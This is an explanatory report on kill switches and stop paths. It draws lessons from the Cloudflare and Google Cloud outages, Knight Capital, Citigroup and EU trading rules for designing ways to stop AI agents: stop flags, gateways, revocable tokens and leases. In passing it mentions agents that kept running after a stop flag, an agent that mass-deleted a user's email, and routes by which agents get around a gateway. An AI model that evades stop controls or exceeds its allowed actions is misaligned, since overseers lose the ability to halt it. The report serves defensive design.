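AI services can also fail along with these systems. Google Cloud (2026) reported that a configuration change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused errors for almost two hours on 27 February 2026. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage disrupted ChatGPT and Claude, among other services, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*. An agent that loses its model this way also stops, but at an arbitrary point in its task, and it may resume when the service returns.

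### The kill switch that caused an outage

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began with a change meant to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request to a website in memory while checking it for attacks, and the company began gradually raising the limit on this memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the rollout, staff noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch.

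In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) explained what went wrong. The firewall works through sets of rules, each of which selects some traffic and applies an action, such as blocking or logging it. An "execute" action runs another set of rules, and the testing tool relied on one to try out rules before their release. Staff had used the kill switch on several occasions, but never on an execute rule. This time the software failed in three steps:

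1. It skipped the execute rule, as the kill switch required.
2. Having skipped the rule, it created no record of the rule's results.
3. Code that gathered the results assumed that every execute rule had such a record. It tried to read the missing one and raised an error, and the visitor saw a blank page instead of the website.

The mistake in the third step had been in the stop path's code for many years. Using the switch on a new kind of rule exposed it.

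The switch took effect at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within about a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Staff reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was flowing again by 09:12. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

Those customers were all on an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that passes traffic between visitors and websites. The newer version handled the same command without an error. In the refund agent's case, the newer workers ignored the stop flag, so an operator running two versions of a program needs to test the stop on both.

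Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that a system meant to improve reliability set off the failure. Staff had followed the standard procedure for using it. The procedure had worked before, which may be why nobody treated this use as new. Cloudflare had responded to its previous outage, 17 days earlier, by promising more global kill switches. Adding switches is still a sensible aim, but each one adds code that needs testing.

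### Customers and staff locked out

The earlier outage, on 18 November, began when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to detect bots. The file then exceeded a limit in the proxy, which crashed. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, puts the first errors on customers' traffic at 11:28 UTC and the return of most traffic at 14:30. (Cloudflare later gave the duration as about two hours and ten minutes, without explaining the difference.)

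Cloudflare's staff took a long time to work out what to stop. The system produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern suggested an attack, as did an outage of Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems and went down at the same time by coincidence. Staff did not stop distributing the file until 14:24, but they then took only six minutes to replace it with an older one and restore most traffic.

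Meanwhile, many customers could not reach their own controls. To change how Cloudflare handled their sites, they had to log in to its dashboard, but the login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Customers who were already logged in and programs with access tokens could still reach the settings, but others were shut out from 11:30 to 13:10. The dashboard became hard to reach again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main fix, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed it.

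When Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control logins to their internal tools, failed, new logins led to an error page but existing sessions continued. Changes to access settings either failed or spread very slowly. If a company had put its agent console behind Access, an engineer who was not already logged in could not have reached the stop button. An agent with an open session could have kept working, and an administrator's attempt to withdraw its access might have failed.

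Cloudflare (2025) acknowledged similar obstacles in *Code Orange*, the recovery plan it published on 19 December. In both outages, its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair, and some internal systems also went down.

### How circular dependencies arise

A circular dependency exists when people need a system to be working in order to repair it. Cloudflare's dashboard had one during the November outage. The dashboard relied partly on Workers KV, a data store that Cloudflare sells and also uses itself, and Workers KV relied on the proxy. Customers who wanted to change their settings because the proxy had failed therefore needed the proxy to reach those settings.

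Each dependency in such a loop can come from a good decision. A bot check protects the login page, and reusing an existing data store saves building another. Sending the store's traffic through the main proxy gives it the same protection customers get. Different teams can make these decisions years apart, and nobody has a reason to trace the whole loop while everything works.

Cloudflare's control plane had an outage in November 2023. *Worth Reading* (2023), a commentary on a networking blog, drew the lesson that growing systems accumulate hidden and circular dependencies, which only a full disaster-recovery test will uncover. A partial test can easily miss them because it leaves running the systems that the emergency tools depend on. For example, a team that tests the stop button on its agent console while everything is working normally doesn't learn whether it could log in during an outage.

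Staff can also bypass a loop. At about 13:05, Cloudflare's staff moved Workers KV and Access to an earlier version of the proxy, where the fault did less damage, and the dashboard recovered within minutes. But the outage had already lasted an hour and a half, and they had to work out the bypass while it was going on.

### Break-glass access and staged changes after the outages

Before the outages, only a handful of people at Cloudflare could use its break-glass access, which covered few tools. In a progress report dated 1 May 2026, Cloudflare said it had checked which tools its engineers need in an emergency and built backup ways to authorise access to 18 key services. After exercises in small teams, it held a drill on 7 April with more than 200 people.

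This is an improvement on a route that few people could use and presumably fewer had practised. Cloudflare gives no figures on how quickly people got in or how many failed to. Wider emergency access is also a risk, because a route around the normal login is useful to an intruder or to an agent running with an employee's credentials. Cloudflare acknowledged in its plan that the procedures would have to change whenever its security technology did, so a successful drill in April does not guarantee access a year later.

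The larger change was to release settings in stages, as Cloudflare already did with new software. Software went first to its employees and then to a growing share of customers, and Cloudflare automatically reversed a release if it caused trouble. Changes to settings went through a separate system that reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare has now built a tool called Snapstone, which bundles a change to settings and releases it in stages with the same checks. It can handle data files, like the one that caused the November outage, and control flags, like the one behind the December outage.

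Cloudflare also changed how its software responds to settings it cannot read. Where possible, the software now keeps the last version that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". Otherwise, it either lets traffic through without the check or blocks it, whichever does less harm. This suits websites but would be dangerous for a stop flag, because the last setting that worked is normally "run", and a worker that could not read the new value would keep running.

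To keep engineers from undoing this work later, Cloudflare wrote a set of coding rules and uses AI to review every code change against them. One rule bans the shortcut that let the oversized file cause a crash. The company argues that such rules would have prevented both outages, which is believable for faults this specific. Rules drawn from past incidents are less likely to catch new kinds of faults.

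The programme also caused an outage before it was complete. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the internet routes of some customers who bring their own internet addresses to its network (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). ITPro's *Cloudflare outage explained* traces the fault to new code that automated a manual task as part of the effort to make changes safer. The code withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, roughly a quarter of those in the service, and the incident lasted just over six hours. This time, some customers could get into the dashboard and restore their own service.

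### Google's red button

Google Cloud had a working emergency switch during its outage on 12 June 2025. The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within its quota (its usage limit). On 29 May Google had added a new type of quota check, along with a "red button" to turn the check off. Google released the code one region at a time, but this didn't test the faulty part because no policy then in use triggered it. Two weeks later someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control began crashing everywhere.

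Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's updates and its full incident report, which together give this timeline.

| Time from the start | What happened |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were investigating |
| Within 10 minutes | They had found the cause and were putting the red button in place |
| About 25 minutes | The button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and regions had begun to recover |
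| About 2 hours | Every region except us-central1, in Iowa, had recovered |
| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control had recovered in us-central1 |

The button worked as intended, and without it Google would probably have had to write and release a repair under pressure. But it took about 15 minutes to prepare and up to another 15 to roll out, so it was closer to a ready-made repair than to a switch. Google doesn't explain the preparation time or say whether anyone had tried the button before.

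Google believes that a feature flag would have caught the fault before it reached customers. Such a flag starts off, and engineers turn it on for a few internal projects first. The red button instead left the new check on everywhere until someone turned it off. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, considers the missing gradual rollout the most embarrassing part of Google's account. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to stop code, though operators learn little from releasing a new stop routine in stages unless someone presses stop during each stage.

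Recovery was slower in us-central1 because, after the button had worked, the many copies of Service Control all read from the same database as they restarted and overloaded it. Randomised exponential backoff can prevent this. A program that fails to connect waits one second before trying again, then two, then four, with a random amount added so that the copies don't all retry together. Service Control didn't have this feature, so engineers had to slow the restarts by hand and send some of the load to other databases.

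Customers also lost some of their ability to notice and respond to problems. Google reported that infrastructure customers were already renting kept running, while requests to manage it failed intermittently. An agent on a rented machine could therefore have kept working while its owner could not shut the machine down. Google's status page was down for about the first hour, and some customers' monitoring failed because it ran on Google Cloud. Google (2025) lists Gmail, Chat and Meet among the affected services, so a company that used them to coordinate its emergency response had trouble doing so. A backup at another provider could also have failed, because the outage disrupted some Cloudflare services, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

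Google promised to make Service Control fail open, so that requests go through when a check breaks. This would have kept most customers online in June. But if a quota limits what an agent can do, failing open would remove that limit during an outage. An operator who relies on a provider's check to contain an agent needs to know whether that check fails open.

### The three outages compared

| | Google Cloud, 12 June | Cloudflare, 18 November | Cloudflare, 5 December |
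|---|---|---|---|
| Had anyone used the switch before? | Google doesn't say | Cloudflare mentions no ready-made switch, and staff replaced the file by hand | Yes, but never on this type of rule |
| Could operators reach their controls? | Google's engineers could, but customers had trouble managing their services | Many customers could not log in, and security systems slowed staff | Yes, but security systems slowed staff |
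| How fast did the remedy spread? | Up to 15 minutes once the button was ready | Most traffic returned within six minutes | About a minute |
| Was the restart safe? | Not in us-central1, where it overloaded a database | Mostly, but login attempts overloaded the dashboard | Yes, as far as Cloudflare reports |

Undoing the kill switch fixed the December outage, and the fix spread as fast as the damage had. In Google's outage, the red button went out by a slower route than the faulty policy, which had spread in seconds through a system built to copy data worldwide.

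Google handled a later restart more carefully. On 20 October 2026 a power failure hit one of its data centres in the London region. The standby generators did not start because their controller was reading the voltage on a supply line that staff had disconnected for repairs after a generator test six days earlier. The same reading blocked engineers from switching to another supply remotely. Once power was back, Google checked the storage systems first and let traffic return gradually, which added more than three hours to the outage but reduced the risk of losing data.

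Google Cloud also reported that data-processing jobs in the affected zone did not respond to cancellation requests until the zone was back. Because the power failure had paused the jobs without shutting them down, a job that a user cancelled during the failure may have started again before the cancellation took effect.

### Stopping everything at once or in stages

The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* treats the December outage as further proof that global configuration changes are dangerous. But a stop command is also a configuration change, and an operator may have good reason to send it everywhere at once. Sending it in stages limits the damage if the command is faulty, but leaves most of the agents running in the meantime.

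An invented example shows how to weigh the two. Suppose 1,000 agents each make one wrong $50 payment every ten minutes, or 100 wrong payments a minute between them. The operator could stop all of them at once, or it could stop 1% immediately, bring the total to 10% after two minutes, and stop the rest after five, checking for trouble at each stage. In the first two minutes, the 990 agents still running would make 198 wrong payments. In the next three, the remaining 900 would make 270. Stopping in stages would therefore allow 468 more wrong payments than stopping all the agents at once, worth $23,400.

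Suppose a faulty stop command sent everywhere would crash the company's website and cost $500,000, while a staged one would reveal the fault at the first stage with almost no damage. Stopping everything at once is cheaper on average if the chance of such a fault is below about 5% ($23,400 divided by $500,000). This calculation leaves out the time needed to find another way to stop the agents if the first stage fails. The chance of a fault might well be below 5% if the operator has recently tried the command on every type of worker, but it might not be if the command has never been used on one of those types.

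By this reasoning, Cloudflare should have rolled out its December change in stages. The testing tool wasn't harming customers, so waiting would have done almost no harm, and the first stage would probably have revealed the error. Google had more reason to act at once in June, because its service was already failing around the world. A faulty button could have done little extra damage, and every minute of delay prolonged the harm.

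Operators can use the same switch either in stages or instantly. Turning off harmless features in stages also tests the switch on parts of the system where it has never been used. Operators can then reserve instant shutoff for agents that are causing harm and for kinds of agent on which the switch has already worked.

Cloudflare argues that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary. Its new system releases them in stages "in most cases", but the company does not say which ones still go out at once. The system automatically reverses a new change that causes trouble during the rollout. This would not help with an agent that starts to misbehave months after its release, when there is no recent change to reverse. The operator would then have to send a new command to stop the agent, and having to release that command in stages would delay the stop.

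## Knight Capital and the trading rules on kill functions

Cloudflare ended its December outage by undoing its latest change. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, also tried undoing its latest change during a software failure on 1 August 2012, but doing so made the failure worse. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than 4 million unintended trades, and the firm lost over $460 million on them.

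Automated trading was also the first field where the law set detailed, testable requirements for kill functions. EU trading firms must be able to cancel all their open orders at once, know which algorithm placed each one, and test their controls every year. Regulators have since checked how well firms comply, so there is some evidence of what such rules achieve.

### How old code caused a $460 million loss

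The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, filled each customer's order by sending one or more "child" orders to exchanges. It once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the router could still run it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, which left Power Peg unable to stop when an order was complete. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the change, presumably because nobody was using it.

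In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg in the same update, so that the flag would switch on only the new code. From 27 July Knight installed the update on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, where the flag still switched on Power Peg.

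Knight had a warning on the morning of the failure. From 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that those customer orders were complete but did not tell the router.

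Staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg now ran on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first response when a system fails after an update, but it is safe only if the old version can handle current inputs. It also depends on a correct diagnosis. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have stopped the trading without a diagnosis, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to do that.

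Each step was a small change or a leftover from one. The SEC identified most of the missing checks in the table, but the one for the reused flag is an inference.

| What went wrong | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|
| Moving the counter broke Power Peg | Retest unused code after changing it |
| The new code reused Power Peg's flag | Give the new feature its own flag |
| A technician missed one server | Have a second technician check all eight |
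| Nobody acted on the 97 emails | Include these messages in the monitoring system |
| The router sent far more orders than it should have | Compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| Staff removed the new code while the router kept trading | Set a rule for when to disconnect a faulty system |

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen gave no alerts, did not show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that exceeded their limits, but the router had none.

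An earlier mistake could have prompted a wider review. In October 2011 Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend, and one trading desk mistakenly kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed how the system involved worked and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. Stand-down drills carry a similar risk, because something left over from a rehearsal can cause a real failure.

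### The US rule that was already in force

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and it began to apply in July 2011, more than a year before the failure.

Paragraph (c) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls that reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The regulation does not mention a kill switch. Paragraph (e) requires brokers to review the controls at least once a year and their chief executives to certify each year that the controls comply.

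Limits of this kind work even if no one has noticed a problem. If Knight had linked its router to a firm-wide limit, the router would have stopped adding to the firm's positions when they reached that limit, whatever the cause.

Knight had assessed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were sufficient. But the assessment mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal any that were missing. Knight did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He should have certified that the controls themselves complied, but nobody noticed the drafting error.

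The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was about 38 times as large, so firms already had a much stronger reason than the penalty to avoid such failures. But they may lack a reason to look for gaps before anything goes wrong. A yearly certificate can give them one if it depends on evidence. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the organisation that oversees US brokers, describes periodic tests of the controls as the source of that evidence.

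### The European duty to cancel open orders

The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. The requirement is in Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since 3 January 2018. A firm must be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted ..." at every trading venue (an exchange or similar market) to which it is connected.

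Kill functions may differ considerably between firms. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, addresses whether firms need a single button for everything and describes the duty as being able to cancel any or all outstanding orders at any or all venues. An operator can test this by placing small orders at several venues, cancelling them all, and checking the venues' records for any that remain.

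Article 12 also requires the firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. With that information, the firm can cancel one faulty algorithm's orders and leave the rest. OpenAI's responders needed similar information in July 2026 to work out which runs belonged to ExploitGym.

Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, because the trades already made would have stood and the router would have immediately sent more orders. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system, and for managing the remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading, which is the market equivalent of reaching a safe state.

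Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have their own kill function, so that they can cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to cancel them itself. This lets the firm withdraw its orders without relying on its own trading system.

Several other duties in Regulation 2017/589 help keep a stop path working, although each leaves room for failure.

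| Article | Duty | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Assess and validate systems, algorithms and governance every year, and correct any deficiencies | A control can fail soon after the assessment |
| 10 | Test every year that systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest volumes of the past six months | The tests must not affect live systems, so a firm may test a copy that differs from them |
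| 11 | Have a designated person review each material change before it is made | The review comes too early to reveal a server missed during the update |
| 15(3) | Disable a trading system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it | The firm may set the number too high |
| 16 | Raise alerts within five seconds, and periodically test the channels for reaching staff in an emergency | Staff may receive an alert and not act on it |

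Article 15(3), which limits repeated execution, is the duty most likely to have reduced Knight's loss. The faulty code processed only 212 customer orders but made about 19,000 trades for each, so even a generous limit would have stopped it early. The duty to test contact channels would have helped the refund agent's owner, whose alert went to an archived channel.

### How controls failed at Citigroup

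Two later incidents at Citigroup's London trading arm show how these controls can deteriorate in a firm subject to rules, audits and regulatory supervision. UK regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in 2024 for failings in its trading controls.

The first incident resembles Knight's. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), in January 2021 a business team asked technicians to switch off some checks in the order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off three other controls, including one that blocked duplicate orders. Nothing happened until May, when a client's order began to generate about 600 child orders a second.

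Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the control that should have sent it was disabled. An exchange noticed the problem at 14:27. Technicians sought approval from the responsible desk and cancelled the client's order by 14:45, which stopped the router from generating more child orders. It had already generated 1,066,493. At 600 a second, that would take about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

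The cancellation worked, but the means of detecting the problem had deteriorated. The regulator also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following trades through all of them. After the January change, a test that sent duplicate orders through every system might have shown that nothing blocked them.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets, describes the second incident. On 2 May 2022, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares entered the amount in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless he scrolled down. He overrode all the warnings he was allowed to override.

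Automatic limits prevented most of the damage. They blocked $255 billion of the order before it reached the trading algorithm and suspended another $163 billion while the algorithm was running. The algorithm was also set to spread its sales over the day, but it still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. A cap on the total value of an order would have blocked the entire order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none.

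The people monitoring trades did much worse than the limits. Eight minutes before the error, the team that monitored such trades handed over to another desk because of staff leave, and that desk did not escalate any of 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out nearly all of its own alerts, and that team emailed the covering desk about 20 minutes after the trader had noticed his own mistake and cancelled the order.

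When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID pandemic, Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending live orders, one of the controls that later failed. It had not checked since then whether the new level was effective. As with the refund agent's tokens, staff loosened a limit to keep legitimate work going, and nothing prompted them to tighten it again.

Citigroup's internal auditors had also warned in June 2018, six months after the EU rules took effect, that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave the firm unable to monitor effectively when someone had activated its kill switch or when trading had resumed. Managers planned to correct the weaknesses by February 2019.

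### What supervisors found at other firms

Citigroup's record alone is weak evidence of how well the rules work, because regulators publish detailed accounts mainly of the firms they punish. Wider reviews are more favourable. In the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), all ten trading firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Most had complete inventories of their algorithms, and their self-assessments had improved since a review in 2018.

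The same review found out-of-date policies and controls with no clearly documented owner. Some firms' self-assessments skipped parts of the regulation. The FCA mainly examined documents, supplemented by data requests and meetings, and its published findings do not mention kill functions. The findings are therefore good evidence that firms have improved their procedures, but weak evidence that firms could stop their algorithms in an emergency.

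The EU's findings were similar. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust". ESMA and national regulators carried out the review after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, according to Deloitte's *Mind the gaps*. Part of Citigroup's mistaken order had gone to those markets. ESMA followed the review with more detailed guidance for supervisors in February 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on algorithmic trading*, 2026).

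The overall effect of the rules is uncertain because nobody can count the errors they have prevented. The most direct evidence is the $418 billion that Citigroup's automatic limits held back in 2022. This evidence supports rules that require limits on each order more strongly than rules that rely on people to respond to alerts.

### What carries over to AI agents

Article 12 works because an open order is unusually easy to stop. It sits at a known venue that keeps a record of it and can cancel it, and few of an AI agent's actions meet those conditions.

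A hypothetical purchasing agent has scheduled five payments for the next day, emailed 40 suppliers, edited 12 shared files and started two subagents before someone stops it. A duty modelled on Article 12 would cover only the payments, which resemble open orders because the bank can list and cancel them. The emails are like completed trades. The operator can restore the files only if earlier versions exist, and doing so may erase colleagues' later work. The subagents may keep taking new actions, as Knight's router did, so the operator has to find them and shut them down.

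An operator can make more of an agent's actions cancellable by delaying them, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. This slows the agent down, and it helps only if somebody notices the problem during the delay. At Citigroup, the algorithm's schedule delayed the trades, which gave the trader time to cancel most of the order.

The requirement to know who is responsible for each order is easier to apply to AI agents. Every payment, email or file change could carry the identity of the agent that made it and of the person or team in charge. A subagent would need its own identity and a link to the agent that started it. This does not work if agents use employees' logins, because the records then do not show whether the agent or the employee acted.

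A kill function at the trading venue is harder to copy for AI agents. An exchange receives every order a firm places there and can cancel those orders when the firm cannot. An agent may use dozens of services that each handle only part of its work, and its operator would need an arrangement with each one. A sensible start would be the services where mistakes are expensive or hard to reverse, such as the refund agent's payment provider.

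The automatic limit on repetition is probably the most useful rule to borrow, because it requires no judgement about what the agent is trying to do. If Summer Yue's mailbox had blocked OpenClaw after 50 deletions until she re-enabled it, she would have lost at most 50 emails. The mailbox would have to enforce the limit, since a single terminal command can delete hundreds of messages. The limit would not stop an agent that does harm through many different actions or one large one.

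Article 4 of Regulation 2017/589 keeps a trading firm fully responsible for software that it buys or outsources. The same principle would suit companies that run agents on another company's model and harness. However, a company needs to understand a product to take responsibility for it in practice. The FCA found that some trading firms did not know enough about how third parties had developed their algorithms.

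Yearly self-assessment is too slow for agents. Knight's failure came five days after it began installing the update, and Citigroup's disabled controls caused problems within four months. Anthropic replaced Claude Code's shortcut for stopping background agents after five weeks. Article 11 suits this pace better because it requires firms to review each "material" change, but it doesn't cover other changes. Some firms in the FCA's review had not clearly defined "material", while others required senior approval for every change.

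Reusing a flag or switching off a duplicate check would hardly have looked material beforehand, and the same is true of each of the five changes to the refund agent. A definition of material change based on size would miss them all. A better test for agents is whether a change could affect who receives an alert, who can press stop, or what the stop command reaches.

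## Designing a stop that does not depend on the agent

An exchange can cancel a trading firm's orders, but few AI agents have a comparable outside party that can stop them, so operators have to build an outside control themselves. They can use a stop flag, a gateway, revocable credentials or a lease. All four work without the model's cooperation, even if the model has lost an instruction or never receives the order to stop.

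A single stop mechanism is rarely enough. Kelly points out in *AI Agent Kill Switches*, a blog post for the software company Waxell, that stopping an agent means ending its run, withdrawing its access, settling work in progress and dealing with its subagents. These steps usually happen in different systems, and any of them can fail while the others succeed.

### A stop flag checked before every action

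The operator presses stop in a console, the console writes "stop" to a shared data store, and every harness reads the store before it acts. How many actions start after the operator presses stop depends on how often the harness reads the store. Joshi compares checking once per step with checking before every tool start and every model request. Checking once per step requires fewer reads, but a step can contain several actions, and any that start after the check go ahead even if the operator has since pressed stop. Checking before each action blocks most of these, although a stop that arrives just after a check is still too late for that action.

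TechTarget, a technology publisher, recommends pushing the stop signal to agents instead of waiting for them to check for it. Pushing is faster, but a worker that is offline when the message goes out can miss it. If the harness also reads the flag before acting, it can respond quickly to pushed messages and still catch a stop it missed.

A fail-closed check stops the harness when the harness cannot reach the data store. TechTarget similarly advises locking or restricting an agent that loses contact with its control plane. However, a brief fault in the store then halts every agent, and a team that has experienced this may let the harness rely indefinitely on the last value it read. Accepting that value for only 30 seconds would be safer, because agents would keep running through short faults and a stop would be delayed by at most 30 seconds.

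The flag's main weakness is that the check is part of the harness, so every new worker pool, retry program or subagent has to include it. A shared library makes this easier, but only for programs that use it and keep it up to date.

### A gateway for all tool calls

A gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's tool calls and forwards those that its rules allow. To stop an agent, the operator changes the agent's rule to "deny", and the gateway blocks the next call. In PolicyLayer's product, an agent without a policy cannot call anything, so deleting its policy also stops it. The company acknowledges that the gateway cannot stop calls it has already forwarded.

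An agent that loses its connection to the gateway can no longer use its tools. If the gateway loses its own connection to the control plane, the agent may continue while the operator's command is delayed. API7's *Offline Resilience* describes a gateway that checks its connection to the control plane every ten seconds and treats it as lost if no answer comes within another ten. The gateway then keeps applying the rules it already has and doesn't receive operators' changes until the connection returns. This makes sense for ordinary traffic, but an operator might prefer a gateway that blocks agents' calls after two minutes without contact and lets other traffic through.

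A gateway covers new workers automatically if they can reach the tools only through it. Kelly says that Waxell's own gateway does not govern an agent that holds a service's credentials itself or uses a locally installed tool server. A developer can create such a route by giving an agent a direct key to get around a slow connection. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which an intermediary keeps the credentials, checks each request and carries out the operation for the agent. An agent that never receives a key cannot use one to bypass the gateway, but it may still be able to delete files on its own machine, because that requires no call to an outside service.

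### Short-lived and revocable credentials

An operator can stop an agent through its credentials by telling the identity system to issue it no more access tokens. Each service then rejects the agent once its current token expires or the service is notified that the token has been revoked. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between short-lived tokens and checking for revocation at every use. Tokens that last five minutes force the agent to keep renewing them, while checking at every use adds a network request to every action. Both slow the agent, but the check can stop it at its next action instead of up to five minutes later.

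To use what the identity company Okta calls a kill switch, an administrator has to disable the agent's record, a linked application and an authorisation server. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. An administrator who disables only the agent's record could easily believe the agent has been fully stopped.

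Work that a token has already authorised can also keep running after the token is revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) gives three examples: the token may have created another token, started a long-running job, or approved a change that a service later completes without checking the token again. The paper proposes tracing each of these back to the original permission and listing it as open or unknown until there is evidence that it has closed.

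*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* reviews a design in which a shared subagent keeps its access as long as at least one independent permission remains valid. One team can then withdraw its permission without disrupting another team's work. But an operator who wants to stop the subagent itself has to withdraw every permission it has.

If the identity system fails, agents with short-lived tokens stop within minutes, even if their operators want them to keep running. A service that checks a token each time it is used must either reject tokens it cannot verify or accept them and lose the ability to stop the agent by revoking its token. After an outage, a team may switch to longer-lived tokens or let services accept unverified ones, and both changes weaken revocation.

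*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including changes to an agent's prompt, model or tools. A team that revokes and reissues credentials at every such change also uses the revocation process regularly, so it is more likely to notice when the process breaks.

### A lease that runs out

A lease gives the agent permission to run for a limited time. The agent or its host machine regularly sends the control plane a heartbeat, a short message reporting its condition, and the control plane responds by renewing the lease. The operator stops the agent by refusing to renew. A broken connection also prevents renewal, so the agent stops even when nobody can reach it.

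The two sides have to agree on when a lease ends, although messages between them take time. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, solves this by having each machine calculate its own expiry:

expiry = time the heartbeat was sent + lease duration − safety margin

Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and the margin is five seconds. The machine sends its heartbeat at 12:00:00, and the coordinator grants the lease at 12:00:02. The machine stops at 12:00:55, but the coordinator treats the lease as valid until 12:01:02. By the time the coordinator assigns the work to a replacement, the first agent should already have stopped.

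A short lease stops an agent sooner but causes more false stops. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, waits 2.5 heartbeat intervals before it marks an agent as unreachable, which allows for one lost message and some delay (*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026)). An agent marked unreachable may still be working behind a broken connection. To guarantee a stop, the harness has to halt when the lease expires. As a backup, a gateway should reject calls without a current lease.

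Kelly's best argument for heartbeats is that normal operation tests them constantly. If renewal breaks, a healthy agent stops and somebody notices, whereas a broken kill switch can go unnoticed until an emergency. The argument holds for faults that prevent renewal, but not for changes that make renewal too easy. After several false stops, a developer might lengthen the lease to a day or write a program that renews it without checking anything. The agent would then appear healthy, and refusing to renew would no longer stop it promptly.

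### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that sells software for connecting business systems, includes Agent Kill Switch in its Omni Gateway. MuleSoft claims in its announcement that an operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or everything in a customer's account. Neither the announcement nor the setup instructions, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, report any tests of the switch, so MuleSoft's claims are best treated as unverified. The instructions are also narrower in scope than the announcement.

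| Claim in the announcement | What the instructions describe |
|---|---|
| A stop can cover a request, a session, an agent or an account | Steps for quarantining one agent |
| A quarantined agent loses every model proxy at once | It loses those to which an administrator has applied the kill switch policy |
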